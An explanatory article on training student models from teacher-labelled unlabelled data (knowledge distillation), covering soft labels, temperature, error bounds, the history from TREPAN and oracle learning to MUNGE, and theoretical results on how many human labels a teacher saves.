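# Training a student model on unlabelled data labelled by a teacher: history and when it helps

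## How the technique works and what it should be compared with

Labelling data with one model to train another is a standard technique in machine learning. The teacher, a trained model, labels a large set of inputs that no person has labelled. The student, usually a smaller or faster model, learns from the teacher's labels and is then used in its place. The teacher can also be an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Researchers developed the method between 2000 and 2006 to shrink ensembles, and it has since spread to speech recognition, image classification and language models. It belongs to a family of methods called knowledge distillation.

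The technique appeals mostly because human labels are expensive while raw photographs, recordings and text are cheap, and because the most accurate models tend to be too slow for the devices that need them. In *Adapt, Label, Distill*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small object detectors for waste sorting, X-rays and similar jobs on labels from SAM 3, a large image model. On the same compact Nvidia computer, SAM 3 processes 2.9 images a second and the student processes 188.

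### The three steps

Suppose developers want a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, foxes, dogs and rabbits. They have 1,000 photographs with labels from people (the original labels) and 100,000 with no labels.

1. They train the teacher on the 1,000 labelled photographs. Suppose it then gets 90% of new photographs right.
2. They run the teacher over the other 100,000, which make up the transfer set, and store its outputs. About 10,000 of its top answers will be wrong, and nobody knows which.
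3. They train the student on the transfer set, with the stored outputs as labels. Usually they add the 1,000 original examples.

The teacher does not change during step 3. Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2023) set out the procedure formally in *SLaM*. They point out that the labelling run takes a lot of computation and happens only once, so the student's developers may have the labels but no access to the teacher. Urner, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz (2011) had earlier described the same scheme in *Access to Unlabeled Data can Speed up Prediction Time* as a way to get a fast student. The scheme first learns from the scarce labels without regard to prediction speed, then uses unlabelled data to turn the result into a predictor that is fast enough. Some versions leave the original labelled examples out of step 3, as in the "blind distillation" of *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled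 Data* (2019), so the student learns about those examples only through the teacher.

### Hard labels, soft labels and the loss

A classifier of this kind first computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher's logits for one photograph are 3.58 for cat, 2.30 for fox, 1.10 for dog and 0 for rabbit. At temperature 1, the softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.72, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities as an example to explain soft labels. The soft label is all four probabilities, while the hard label is "cat", or (1, 0, 0, 0).

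Training needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the label $p$. The usual one is cross-entropy:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

Suppose the student, halfway through training, gives this photograph probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Its cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.40$, or 0.92, against the hard label and 1.04 against the soft label. The soft-label cross-entropy reaches its minimum, 0.81, when the student reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly. The excess over that minimum, about 0.24 here, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which many papers use in place of cross-entropy. For a fixed teacher the two differ by a constant, so they train the student identically.

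The direction in which each label pushes the student matters more. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the label's, and training moves the logit the opposite way. With the hard label, the slopes are −0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, so training pushes cat up and, of the three wrong classes, pushes fox down hardest. With the soft label, they are −0.32, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.08. Dog now gets a harder push down than fox, because the photograph looks a bit like a fox.

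Raising the temperature helps when the teacher assigns nearly all the probability to one class. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. For another 2 it may be the other way round. These differences carry information about the shapes, but probabilities so close to zero hardly affect the cross-entropy. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities out; at $\tau = 2$ the cat photograph's soft label becomes 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08. Both models use the raised temperature during training, and the student goes back to 1 afterwards. At very high temperatures the procedure amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits, after each set is shifted to average zero.

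Where true labels exist, developers can train on both kinds at once with a mixed loss:

$$L = w\,\tau^2\, H\big(p_{\text{teacher}}^{\tau},\, p_{\text{student}}^{\tau}\big) + (1-w)\, H\big(y,\, p_{\text{student}}\big)$$

Here $y$ is the original label, and the mixing weight $w$ is the share of the loss that comes from the teacher. The gradients of the first term shrink in proportion to $1/\tau^2$, so without the factor $\tau^2$, changing the temperature would also change the mix. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the original labels than on the teacher's. Some papers apply $w$ to the original-label term instead, so a reported weight of 0.9 can mean nearly opposite things.

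A photograph from the transfer set has no $y$, so only the first term applies to it. Kontonis and colleagues weight every example equally in their basic version. With 1,000 real labels and 100,000 from the teacher, about 99% of the terms in the loss therefore use the teacher's labels, even if no one intended that mix.

### Two near relatives

Much of the distillation literature uses no new inputs. In Hinton and colleagues' best-known experiment, the teacher and the student trained on the same 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The large teacher network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, trained without regularisation (measures against overfitting), made 146 errors with the original labels alone and 74 when the teacher's soft labels were added as a target. Since there were no new images, the gain had to come from the soft labels. Hard teacher labels would have added almost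 nothing, because a good teacher's hard labels on its own training data mostly match the original ones.

On new inputs, even a hard label adds information, but it is wrong far more often than on the inputs the teacher was trained on. Kontonis and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on a tenth of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Its top answer was right on 52.78% of test images, so as a teacher it would give almost half of new photographs a wrong hard label. The right answer was among its top ten for 83.55% of test images, and a soft label keeps these lower-ranked answers, which a hard label discards.

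The other related technique is self-training, in which a model labels new data for a successor of the same kind or size, often over several rounds. No stronger or slower model produces the labels, so they lack anything the model cannot work out from the original ones. Yang and colleagues' detectors allow a direct comparison. When a detector trained on about 5% of the labels produced the rest itself, the largest student's average score over six datasets rose by 1.7 points. It rose by 5.9 points when SAM 3, adapted with the same 5%, produced them. Part of that difference comes from knowledge SAM 3 gained in its earlier training, which unlabelled waste photographs would not have supplied, however many were used.

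### Three meanings of "better"

The claim that a student did better than it would have with the original labels is ambiguous because it doesn't specify the baseline.

One baseline is the same student trained only on the small labelled set, here the 1,000 photographs. Any practitioner can run this comparison because the labels are already available, and it shows whether using the teacher and the unlabelled data was worth the effort. The comparison should account for training time. Yang and colleagues raised their smallest detector's score on waste sorting from 32.5 to 35.1 just by training it for longer on the same few labels, and someone who ignored training time would have credited that gain to the teacher.

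A much tougher comparison is with the same student when it also has true labels for the whole transfer set. This isolates the quality of the teacher's labels, since the inputs are the same. Practitioners can rarely run this comparison because they would have to pay for the labels the technique is meant to save. Researchers can run it by taking a fully labelled dataset and hiding most of the labels.

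Then there is the teacher itself. Anyone who still has the teacher can score both models on labelled test data that neither trained on.

Yang and colleagues ran all three. Their scores, for the largest student, are mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well a detector finds and names objects:

| Dataset | Student, about 5% of labels only | Student, teacher labels added | Student, all true labels | Teacher |
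|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage | 30.8 | 51.6 | 54.1 | 58.8 |
| Fruitjes | 60.4 | 68.1 | 69.9 | 64.0 |
| Floating Waste | 36.4 | 40.0 | 50.3 | 41.1 |
| VisDrone | 12.5 | 18.5 | 20.3 | 27.1 |
| Xray | 73.0 | 69.8 | 77.1 | 67.5 |
| Pig Detection | 60.8 | 61.7 | 72.6 | 60.7 |

On five of the six datasets, the student beat a small detector trained only on the few real labels. It beat its teacher on three, and never beat a detector trained on true labels for all the data. On Xray, the student beat its teacher but did worse than the labels-only detector, because the teacher was also worse than that detector. A student beating its teacher is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the teacher helped.

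Teacher labels can beat true labels on the same inputs, at least under favourable conditions. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical students on the same images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in a hundred classes. One student in each pair trained on true labels and the other on the teacher's soft labels. With a tenth of the images, the true labels gave 35.4% accuracy and the soft labels 60.8%. With all the images, the gap shrank to about two points. However, the teacher had trained on the true labels of the full collection, ten times as many images as the students had in the first test. By contrast, the teacher in the cat-and-fox example has 1,000 labels and the student trains on 100,000 images. The CIFAR-100 result shows how much information a soft label can carry, but I would not expect gains that large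 from a teacher with few labels.

### The error bound

A short argument limits how bad the student can be. Take any photograph that the student gets wrong. Either the teacher gets it wrong too, or the teacher gets it right, in which case the two models must have given different answers. Every student error falls into one of these groups, so

$$\Pr(\text{student wrong}) \le \Pr(\text{teacher wrong}) + \Pr(\text{student} \neq \text{teacher})$$

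The last term is the disagreement rate, the opposite of fidelity, which is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's.

The example teacher has a 10% error rate, and the disagreement rates here are invented but plausible. A student trained on 5,000 transfer photographs might disagree with the teacher on 15% of new ones, which caps its error at 25% (10% + 15%). With 20,000 photographs, the disagreement might be 8% and the cap 18%. With 100,000, they might be 3% and 13%. No amount of transfer data brings the cap below 10%, because the teacher is fixed and more photographs only help the student match it more closely, without adding any human judgement about what the photographs show.

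Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, ran nearly this experiment. Their teacher, a small network trained on just 200 MNIST digits, was right 84% to 86% of the time. They trained an identical network on its labels for the 60,000 MNIST training images and then for up to 697,932 more from a larger collection of handwritten characters. The student came to agree with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, and its accuracy matched the teacher's to within the variation between runs.

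Disagreement between student and teacher does not always shrink so easily. The student may be too small to reproduce the teacher, or training may fail to find weights that reproduce it even when they exist. For example, Stanton and colleagues never got near 99% agreement with a larger network on CIFAR-100, although teacher and student had the same design. Training on a transfer set that differs from the actual task's inputs may also do little to reduce disagreement on those inputs, which is the disagreement that matters.

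None of this stops a student from beating its teacher, because the bound is a ceiling. The exact account is

$$\text{student error} = \text{teacher error} - \text{corrections} + \text{new mistakes}$$

where corrections are inputs that only the teacher gets wrong and new mistakes are inputs that only the student gets wrong. Suppose the example teacher is wrong on 100 of 1,000 test photographs and the student disagrees with it on 30. If all 30 are new mistakes, the student's error is 13% and it sits right at the bound. If all 30 are corrections, the error is 7%. With 25 corrections and 5 new mistakes it is 8%, two points better than the teacher.

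The rate of disagreement therefore limits how much better or worse than its teacher a student can be, and a perfect copy has exactly its teacher's error. On CIFAR-100, Stanton and colleagues' student was more accurate than a teacher with the same architecture when the transfer set was small. As the set grew, agreement rose and the student's advantage disappeared. Closer copying helps when the teacher is clearly the better model. When they used an ensemble of three networks as the teacher, more transfer data raised agreement and slightly raised accuracy.

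*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows how loose the bound can be. The teacher is a simple rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and otherwise gives no label. The student is a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model. On the negative reviews that the rule covers, the rule is wrong 11% of the time and the student disagrees with it 12% of the time, so the bound allows an error of 23%. The student's actual error was 4%. On the positive reviews, the rule's error was 33%, the disagreement 29% and the student's error 35%. These figures are worst cases over five runs, so calculations from them are only rough. With two classes, they imply that the student corrected the rule on around 9 or 10% of the negative reviews and made new mistakes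 on 2 or 3%, while on the positive reviews it made slightly more new mistakes than corrections. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) links a student's gain over a weaker teacher to the amount of disagreement between them, but on the positive reviews here the student often disagreed with the rule without improving on it.

Agreement with the teacher is an easy way to judge a student without labels, but *K2P* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to choose instructions for small language models, warns that it can reward shared mistakes. In the photograph example, the student with 25 corrections agrees with its teacher 97% of the time. A student that copied all 100 of the teacher's errors would score 100%, and we would need labelled test photographs to find that it was the worse of the two.

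## Oracle learning and model compression, 2000 to 2006

The first researchers who trained one model on another's outputs did so to get a model that agreed with its teacher. In the 1990s a neural network was often the most accurate model for a task, but people could not tell from its weights how it reached its answers. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin wanted a model that people could read and that classified examples as the network did.

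### Querying a trained network

Earlier methods searched through possible rules for ones that described a network's behaviour. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated rule extraction as a learning problem instead. A trained network will classify any input, including a made-up one, so a program can generate inputs, label them with the network and learn rules from the labelled examples. They found this more efficient than searching.

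Their next algorithm, TREPAN, did the same for decision trees, which classify an example by putting it through a series of tests. An ordinary tree-building program splits the training examples at every test, so it has only a few left when it chooses tests near the bottom of the tree. At each point in the tree, TREPAN generates more inputs that satisfy all the tests leading there and labels them with the network, so that it has at least 1,000 examples for choosing the next test. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data.

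Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), compared TREPAN's trees with trees that C4.5, a standard program of the time, built from the original labels. All figures are percentages of test examples:

| Data set | Network (teacher) accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree (student) accuracy | Student's agreement with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
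| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The student beat the C4.5 tree on all four data sets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The biggest gain was on heart disease, which had only 303 examples. There TREPAN closed four-fifths of the gap between C4.5 and the network. On protein-coding DNA, with 20,000 examples, it closed less than a third. TREPAN also beat ID2-of-3, a program that learned from the original labels, on all four data sets. Both programs could use a more flexible kind of test than C4.5 could, in which an example passes if it meets at least a set number of conditions from a list, so such tests don't explain TREPAN's gains.

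On the promoters, the tree's predictions matched the true labels more often than they matched the network's predictions. Because there were only two classes, the figures imply that the tree corrected the network on almost 6% of the examples and made new mistakes on almost 9%.

Pedro Domingos applied the idea to ensembles in 1997, again for readability. The teacher was a "bagged" ensemble, whose members each trained on a different random resample of the data. Domingos's program, CMM, generated a large number of examples, labelled them with the ensemble, added the original examples and trained an ordinary rule learner on all of them. On 26 data sets, Domingos (1998) found that the resulting rules kept an average of 60% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy over a single run of the rule learner. For instance, if the single run got 80% right and the ensemble 85%, the new rules would get 83%. The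 rule sets were typically two to six times as complex as the single run's, and generating more examples made them more accurate but also more complex.

Zeng and Martinez (2000), in *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers*, trained their student on the ensemble's soft labels, whereas the trees and rules had learned from hard labels. Their aim was also closer to the modern one, since they wanted to save storage and computation and did not need a model that people could read. Across many data sets, a single network came close to the accuracy of the whole ensemble. They still used artificial inputs, drawn from a statistical model of the training data.

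### Menke's oracle learning

Joshua Menke, a master's student of Martinez's at Brigham Young University, replaced the artificial inputs with real ones. In *Artificial Neural Network Simplification Through Oracle Learning* (2002), Menke pointed out that the data needed for an accurate statistical model grow exponentially with the number of input features. Recordings of speech and images of text, though, were already plentiful. Menke's example is a mobile phone that dials spoken numbers. The best network has 800 hidden nodes (the units between its inputs and outputs), but the phone has room for only 100.

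Menke found the teacher, which he called the oracle, by training larger and larger networks on the labelled data until accuracy on separate labelled data stopped rising. The teacher then scored every class for each unlabelled example, and the student learned from all of these scores. The scores were each between 0 and 1 and did not have to add up to one. In one of Menke's illustrations, the teacher's scores for five classes are 0.27, 0.34, 0.45, 0.89 and 0.29, and the student's are 0.19, 0.43, 0.30, 0.77 and 0.04. The training signal is the teacher's score minus the student's, which gives 0.08, −0.09, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.25. The teacher's answer is the fourth class. The largest correction raises the student's score for the fifth class, which is much too low, whereas a hard label for the fourth class would have lowered it further.

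The first experiment used TIDIGITS, a collection of recorded spoken digits. The networks classified 16-millisecond slices of sound by phoneme (speech sound), and a separate decoder combined the phonemes into words. Menke trained teachers on 150, 500, 1,000 or 4,000 labelled utterances. These labels were partly machine-generated, since a trained network had used the correct words to estimate where each phoneme began and ended. Each teacher then labelled the full training set of 15,322 utterances for students with 20, 50 or 100 hidden nodes.

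A good decoder might have hidden the students' weaknesses, so Menke ran a second experiment without one, on images of letters and digits. The transfer set was the same 400,000 labelled characters in all four settings, but in three settings Menke withheld most of the labels from the teachers. The students had between 32 and 512 hidden nodes. In both experiments, Menke trained five students for each combination of sizes and compared them with networks of the same size trained directly on the labelled examples.

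On average, the students made 15.16% fewer errors than the directly trained networks on speech and 11.40% fewer on characters. These are relative cuts, so the speech figure would take an error rate of 10% down to about 8.5%. The averages conceal large differences between the settings:

| Task | Labelled examples | Teacher's hidden nodes | Average cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 150 | 250 | 22.86% |
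| Speech | 500 | 800 | 27.23% |
| Speech | 1,000 | 800 | 4.11% |
| Speech | 4,000 | 800 | 6.44% |
| Characters | 20,000 | 2,048 | 17.75% |
| Characters | 50,000 | 4,096 | 14.00% |
| Characters | 100,000 | 1,024 | 10.87% |
| Characters | 400,000 | 2,048 | 2.45% |

(Both the thesis and Menke and Martinez (2003), in *Simplifying OCR Neural Networks with Oracle Learning*, put the smallest set of characters at 4,000. That looks like a slip, since they also describe it as 5% of 400,000, which is 20,000.)

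Smaller students gained more. On speech, error fell by an average of 21.47% for students with 20 hidden nodes and 7.56% for those with 100. On characters, it fell by 17.41% for students with 32 nodes and 2.24% for those with 512. This would be expected if the students copy their teachers closely. Such a student can gain about as much as the gap between the teacher and a directly trained network of the student's size, and that gap is small for large networks.

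In one setting, with 100 hidden nodes and 1,000 labelled utterances, the student had a higher average error than the directly trained network. Menke suggests that 100-node networks in general may have needed more teacher-labelled speech than the experiment supplied. With only five runs per setting, the difference could also have been due to chance.

There is some evidence that more unlabelled speech would have helped. In five extra runs with the teacher trained on 500 utterances, students given about 15,000 teacher-labelled utterances did 12% better than students given 4,000. The teacher and its labelled data were the same, so the improvement came from the additional utterances.

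In the last row of the table, only the labels differed. The student and the directly trained network saw the same 400,000 characters, the student with the teacher's outputs and the other network with the true labels. Menke thought the 2.45% cut might be noise, but it was consistent across all four student sizes, and he wondered whether a small network learns a teacher's outputs more easily than zeros and ones. Most of the gain in the other rows must have come from the extra inputs.

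The speech results for 150 utterances also depended on another 1,000 labelled utterances, which Menke used to choose the size of the teacher and which version of each student to keep. A developer with only 150 labelled utterances could not have done that, and one with 1,150 would have trained on most of them.

The students kept 99.64% of their teachers' accuracy on speech and 98.95% on characters. These percentages are the students' accuracy divided by the teachers', and they don't measure how often student and teacher gave the same answer. Menke and Martinez (2009) report that the students were on average 7% of the teachers' size for speech and 6% for characters.

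Menke also tried adding random jitter to the labelled examples instead of using real unlabelled data. The thesis reports in a single sentence, without figures, that the early experiments "did not yield promising results". Using 100-node students as teachers for 20-node students also gave discouraging results.

### Model compression and MUNGE

Often the teacher has already used all the available data, leaving none for the student. *Model Compression* (2006), by Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil, addressed this problem and gave the method one of its usual names. The teachers were large ensembles of many different kinds of model, and the student was a single neural network. The student outperformed the same kind of network trained on the original data. Papamakarios (2015), in *Distilling Model Knowledge*, notes that the student also ran hardly any risk of overfitting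 because it had so many labelled inputs.

Much of the 2006 paper is about where the inputs should come from. A classifier for handwritten digits only has to work on images that look like digits, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images. A small student can't match a large ensemble on every possible input, so the artificial inputs need to resemble the real ones. Bucilă and colleagues tried generating them with naive Bayes, a simple statistical model that largely ignores how features vary together, and it did poorly. They proposed MUNGE, which mixes each real example with its closest neighbour and doesn't use a statistical model of the data.

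The blog post *Model Compression and MUNGE* includes a Python version of the procedure and covers the case where every feature is numeric. MUNGE has two settings, a swap probability $p$ and a number $s$ that controls the noise.

1. Scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, and make a working copy of the data.
2. Take the first example in the copy and find its nearest neighbour.
3. Go through the features one at a time. With probability $p$, swap the two examples' values and add noise. Each new value comes from a normal distribution centred on the other example's old value, with a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two old values divided by $s$.
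4. Do the same for every other example. The altered copy is one batch of artificial inputs. For another batch, start again from the original data.

Suppose the data describe three patients by age and blood pressure, $p$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 2. Patient A starts at (0.20, 0.50), B at (0.30, 0.70) and C at (0.80, 0.10).

A's nearest neighbour is B. Suppose the random draw selects age but not blood pressure. The ages differ by 0.10, so the standard deviation is 0.05. A's new age comes from a distribution centred on 0.30 and might be 0.33. B's new age comes from one centred on 0.20 and might be 0.18. On B's turn, suppose the draw selects neither feature.

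C's nearest neighbour is now A, which is far away. This time the draw selects only blood pressure. The two values are 0.10 and 0.50, so the standard deviation is 0.20. C's new value might be 0.42 and A's 0.16.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | (0.20, 0.50) | (0.30, 0.70) | (0.80, 0.10) |
| After A's turn | (0.33, 0.50) | (0.18, 0.70) | (0.80, 0.10) |
| After B's turn | (0.33, 0.50) | (0.18, 0.70) | (0.80, 0.10) |
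| After C's turn | (0.33, 0.16) | (0.18, 0.70) | (0.80, 0.42) |

The ensemble then labels the three patients in the bottom row, none of whom exists.

The noise depends on how far apart the neighbours are. Where real examples are close together, the artificial ones stay close to them. An isolated example such as C produces larger changes, and some of the resulting combinations of values may never occur in real data. If two neighbours have the same value for a feature, the standard deviation is zero and the value doesn't change. In images of characters, a corner pixel that is blank in both neighbours stays blank, whereas ordinary jitter would add noise to it. That may be why jitter failed for Menke, though the thesis has too little detail to tell.

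According to the blog post, the settings matter a great deal. Nothing changes when $p$ is 0, and when $p$ is 1 and there is little noise, the two neighbours swap all their features, which gives back almost the original data. The new combinations come from swapping only some features.

### Later tests of artificial inputs

Papamakarios measured how much the choice of inputs matters. The teacher was an ensemble of 30 networks trained on the 60,000 MNIST digits, and it got 98.67% of the test images right. The student had a tenth as many hidden units as one member of the ensemble. It learned from the teacher's soft labels on one of three kinds of input: the MNIST training images, images from a generative model called NADE, or random noise in every pixel. NADE learns from real images and generates new ones pixel by pixel, with each pixel depending on those before it. Papamakarios ran everything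 twice, with all the MNIST images and with a tenth of them:

| Student's training inputs and labels | Test accuracy, 60,000 images | Test accuracy, 6,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, true labels | 97.14% | 94.43% |
| Real images, teacher's labels | 97.46% | 94.63% |
| NADE images, teacher's labels | 97.60% | 96.64% |
| Random noise, teacher's labels | 91.98% | 85.04% |

On the same real images, the teacher's labels gave no clear gain in accuracy over the true ones, since both differences are within the margin of error. New inputs from NADE made a clear difference only when real images were scarce. Even then, the comparison favours the method, because the ensemble had trained on all 60,000 labels and the directly trained network on only 6,000. Still, a generative model can help even when it has few examples to learn from. The student gained two points from NADE's images when NADE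 had learned from only 6,000 real ones, although the images it produced were visibly worse.

The student trained on noise classified 92% of real digits correctly without having seen one, though it scored more than five points lower than with direct training. Its accuracy fell to 85% in the second column. Papamakarios set training at 40 passes over the available data, so the students in that column also trained on a tenth as many inputs. A shortage of images can't explain the drop, since the noise did not depend on MNIST.

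Papamakarios also trained students to match the teacher's derivatives, which describe how its outputs change when a pixel changes slightly. With 6,000 real images, matching derivatives gave 96.36% accuracy, against 94.63% for matching outputs. With all 60,000, matching derivatives did worse, at 96.50% against 97.46%. It also requires access to the teacher, because the stored labels don't include the derivatives.

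Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018), in *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, compared MUNGE with a newer way of generating inputs, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce artificial data and the other to tell it from real data. Their teacher was a random forest of 500 decision trees, and the student was a single tree. They generated nine artificial examples for every real one.

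On 100,000 examples from Higgs, a particle physics data set, a tree trained on the true labels was 62.1% accurate. Replacing those labels with the forest's raised accuracy only to 62.7%, but a tree trained on GAN data with the forest's labels reached 69.6%. On a set of web pages, most of the gain came from relabelling the real examples. Results there are given as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The tree's AUC rose from 0.731 to 0.856 with the forest's labels on the real pages and to 0.882 with GAN data, close to the forest's 0.889.

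MUNGE did about as well as the GAN. It scored 69.5% on Higgs and 0.879 on the web pages, and both methods scored 0.918 on a set of telescope readings. On a version of Higgs with only 1,000 examples, MUNGE scored 60.3% and the GAN 59.0%. However, Liu and colleagues chose MUNGE's settings to maximise the student's score on the test set. Someone using MUNGE in practice couldn't do this, and would probably get somewhat worse results because the method is so sensitive to its settings. The near-ties therefore probably understate how well the GAN performs relative to MUNGE, and MUNGE's one clear win may be due to the tuning.

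The same GAN data harmed the student or barely helped it when Liu and colleagues trained it without a teacher. They explain that in ordinary training, a wrong label on an artificial example teaches the student something false about the world, but a student learning to copy its teacher needs only the teacher's output, which is available for any input.

The inputs still have to resemble real ones. In a test on image classifiers, students did much worse when the GAN had trained only briefly. The most extreme case was Caltech-256, a varied collection of photographs in 256 categories. Each category had too few pictures for the GAN to learn from, so the images it generated looked little like photographs. After one pass over these images, a student was barely more accurate than a model that always guesses the most common category, while a student trained on the teacher's labels for real photographs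 did far better.

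## How many labels a teacher saves, and what its errors cost

The early experiments showed only that a teacher's labels often help. In 2011, Urner and colleagues proved that under certain conditions these labels are guaranteed to reduce the number of human labels needed. In their setting, the student must be fast or easy to interpret, so it comes from a restricted family such as linear classifiers, while the teacher can be a richer model. They compared training with such a teacher to every method that trains the student on labelled examples alone.

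### Three points on a line

Their proof is based on a small example. Suppose all the data fall on three points of a line. The outer points, A and C, are positive and the middle one, B, is negative. A linear classifier can only cut the line once and label everything on one side positive, so it must get at least one point wrong. B makes up 50% of the data, A 26% and C 24%. The best cut misclassifies only C, for an error of 24%, while misclassifying only A gives an error of 26%.

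A learner that has only labelled examples must therefore find out which of A and C is more common. After $n$ examples, the observed difference between their shares has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. The true difference of two percentage points is twice this standard deviation after about 5,000 examples. A difference of 0.2 points would take about 500,000. Ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many examples, so the number of labels grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the extra error the developer will accept.

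Counting how often A and C occur doesn't require labels, though. Twenty labelled examples will include all three points more than 99% of the time, and a teacher that can treat each point separately will then learn all three labels correctly. It can label 5,000 unlabelled examples, which the student uses to find the better cut. The developer pays for 20 labels instead of the 5,000 that direct training needed.

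The teacher's task is easier because its family contains a perfect model, so any model that gets a labelled example wrong can be ruled out. A model with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ gets all $n$ examples right with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the number of labels needed to rule out all the bad models grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. The student's family has no perfect model, so one mistake isn't enough to rule out a model, and the learner has to compare error rates.

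### The theorem and its numbers

The general result depends on how flexible each family of models is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the models in a family can label in every possible combination. It is 2 for cuts on a line, since no single cut can label three points in a row positive, negative, positive.

The first step, Lemma 1 in the paper, limits the damage from a teacher's errors. If the teacher's error is at most $\varepsilon_0$ and the student has enough teacher-labelled examples, then with high probability

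$$\text{student error} \le \text{error of the best simple model} + 2\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon$$

The teacher's error $\varepsilon_0$ counts twice, first because the wrong labels can make the best simple model look worse by $\varepsilon_0$, so training may select another model. That model's true error can also be $\varepsilon_0$ higher than its disagreement with the teacher, as in the basic error bound.

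Theorem 2 gives sufficient sample sizes when some model in the teacher's family makes no errors. Let $d_T$ and $d_S$ be the VC dimensions of the teacher's and the student's families, and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of failure. The student comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best simple model given

$$\frac{12}{\varepsilon}\left(d_T \ln\frac{36}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right) \text{ labelled and } \frac{576}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2d_S \ln\frac{36}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right) \text{ unlabelled examples.}$$

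The $1/\varepsilon^2$ has moved to the unlabelled examples. For linear classifiers trained without unlabelled data, Urner and colleagues used the three points to prove that some tasks require at least

$$\frac{1-(1.5\varepsilon)^2}{2(1.5\varepsilon)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{8\delta(1-2\delta)}$$

labelled examples. On a line, a teacher that can combine two cuts classifies the three points perfectly, and its family also has a VC dimension of 2. With $\delta$ at 1%, the formulas give:

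| Extra error allowed | Labels that suffice with a teacher | Labels needed without unlabelled data | Unlabelled examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27,000 | 5,700 | 220 million |
| 0.1% | 324,000 | 566,000 | 28 billion |
| 0.01% | 3.8 million | 57 million | 3.3 trillion |

The formulas don't prove any saving in the first row, although 20 labels were enough in the example. The figures for the teacher have to cover every possible distribution of the data, so they are very cautious. They prove there is a saving once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and that it keeps growing as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but they aren't suitable for deciding how many examples to label.

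The paper's experiment shows a saving at a realistic scale. The task was to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST. The student was a linear classifier on the raw pixels. The teacher compared each image with its training images by measuring how far apart their strokes lay. It was much more accurate than the student but far too slow for normal use. Urner and colleagues trained the teacher on 500 to 5,000 labelled images and had it label about 55,000 more.

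With 3,500 labelled images, the student did as well as a linear classifier trained directly on 20,000. Direct training hardly improved beyond 20,000 labels, so the student was close to the best any linear classifier could do. The theorem would have required about 74 billion unlabelled images to come within one percentage point of that.

They also tried a teacher that copies the label of the most similar training image. The teacher and its student were both less accurate than with stroke matching, but the saving in labels was still large. The guarantee for this teacher assumes that examples close together rarely have different labels, instead of assuming a perfect model. If clusters with different labels lie at least a distance $\lambda$ apart, the number of labels needed again grows as $1/\varepsilon$, but it also grows with $(\sqrt{d}/\lambda)^d$, where $d$ is the number of features. With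 $\lambda$ at 0.1, that factor is 200 for two features and $10^{15}$ for ten. An MNIST image has 784 features, so this guarantee doesn't explain why the experiment worked.

### When the saving disappears

If the best model in the teacher's family is wrong 5% of the time, Lemma 1 allows the student to be ten percentage points worse than the best simple model, however much unlabelled data there is. Finding the best teacher also then means comparing imperfect models, which requires the $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels that the method was meant to avoid.

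The unlabelled data must also come from the task itself. Suppose A makes up 45% of the real data and C 5%, but these shares are reversed in the transfer set. Even with a perfect teacher, the student misclassifies A and gets 45% of the real data wrong instead of 5%. More unlabelled data from the same source would make this outcome more certain. *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) studies learners whose labelled examples come from a different task. It proves that if the final model must come from a restricted family, these learners need data from the real task, though unlabelled data can be enough.

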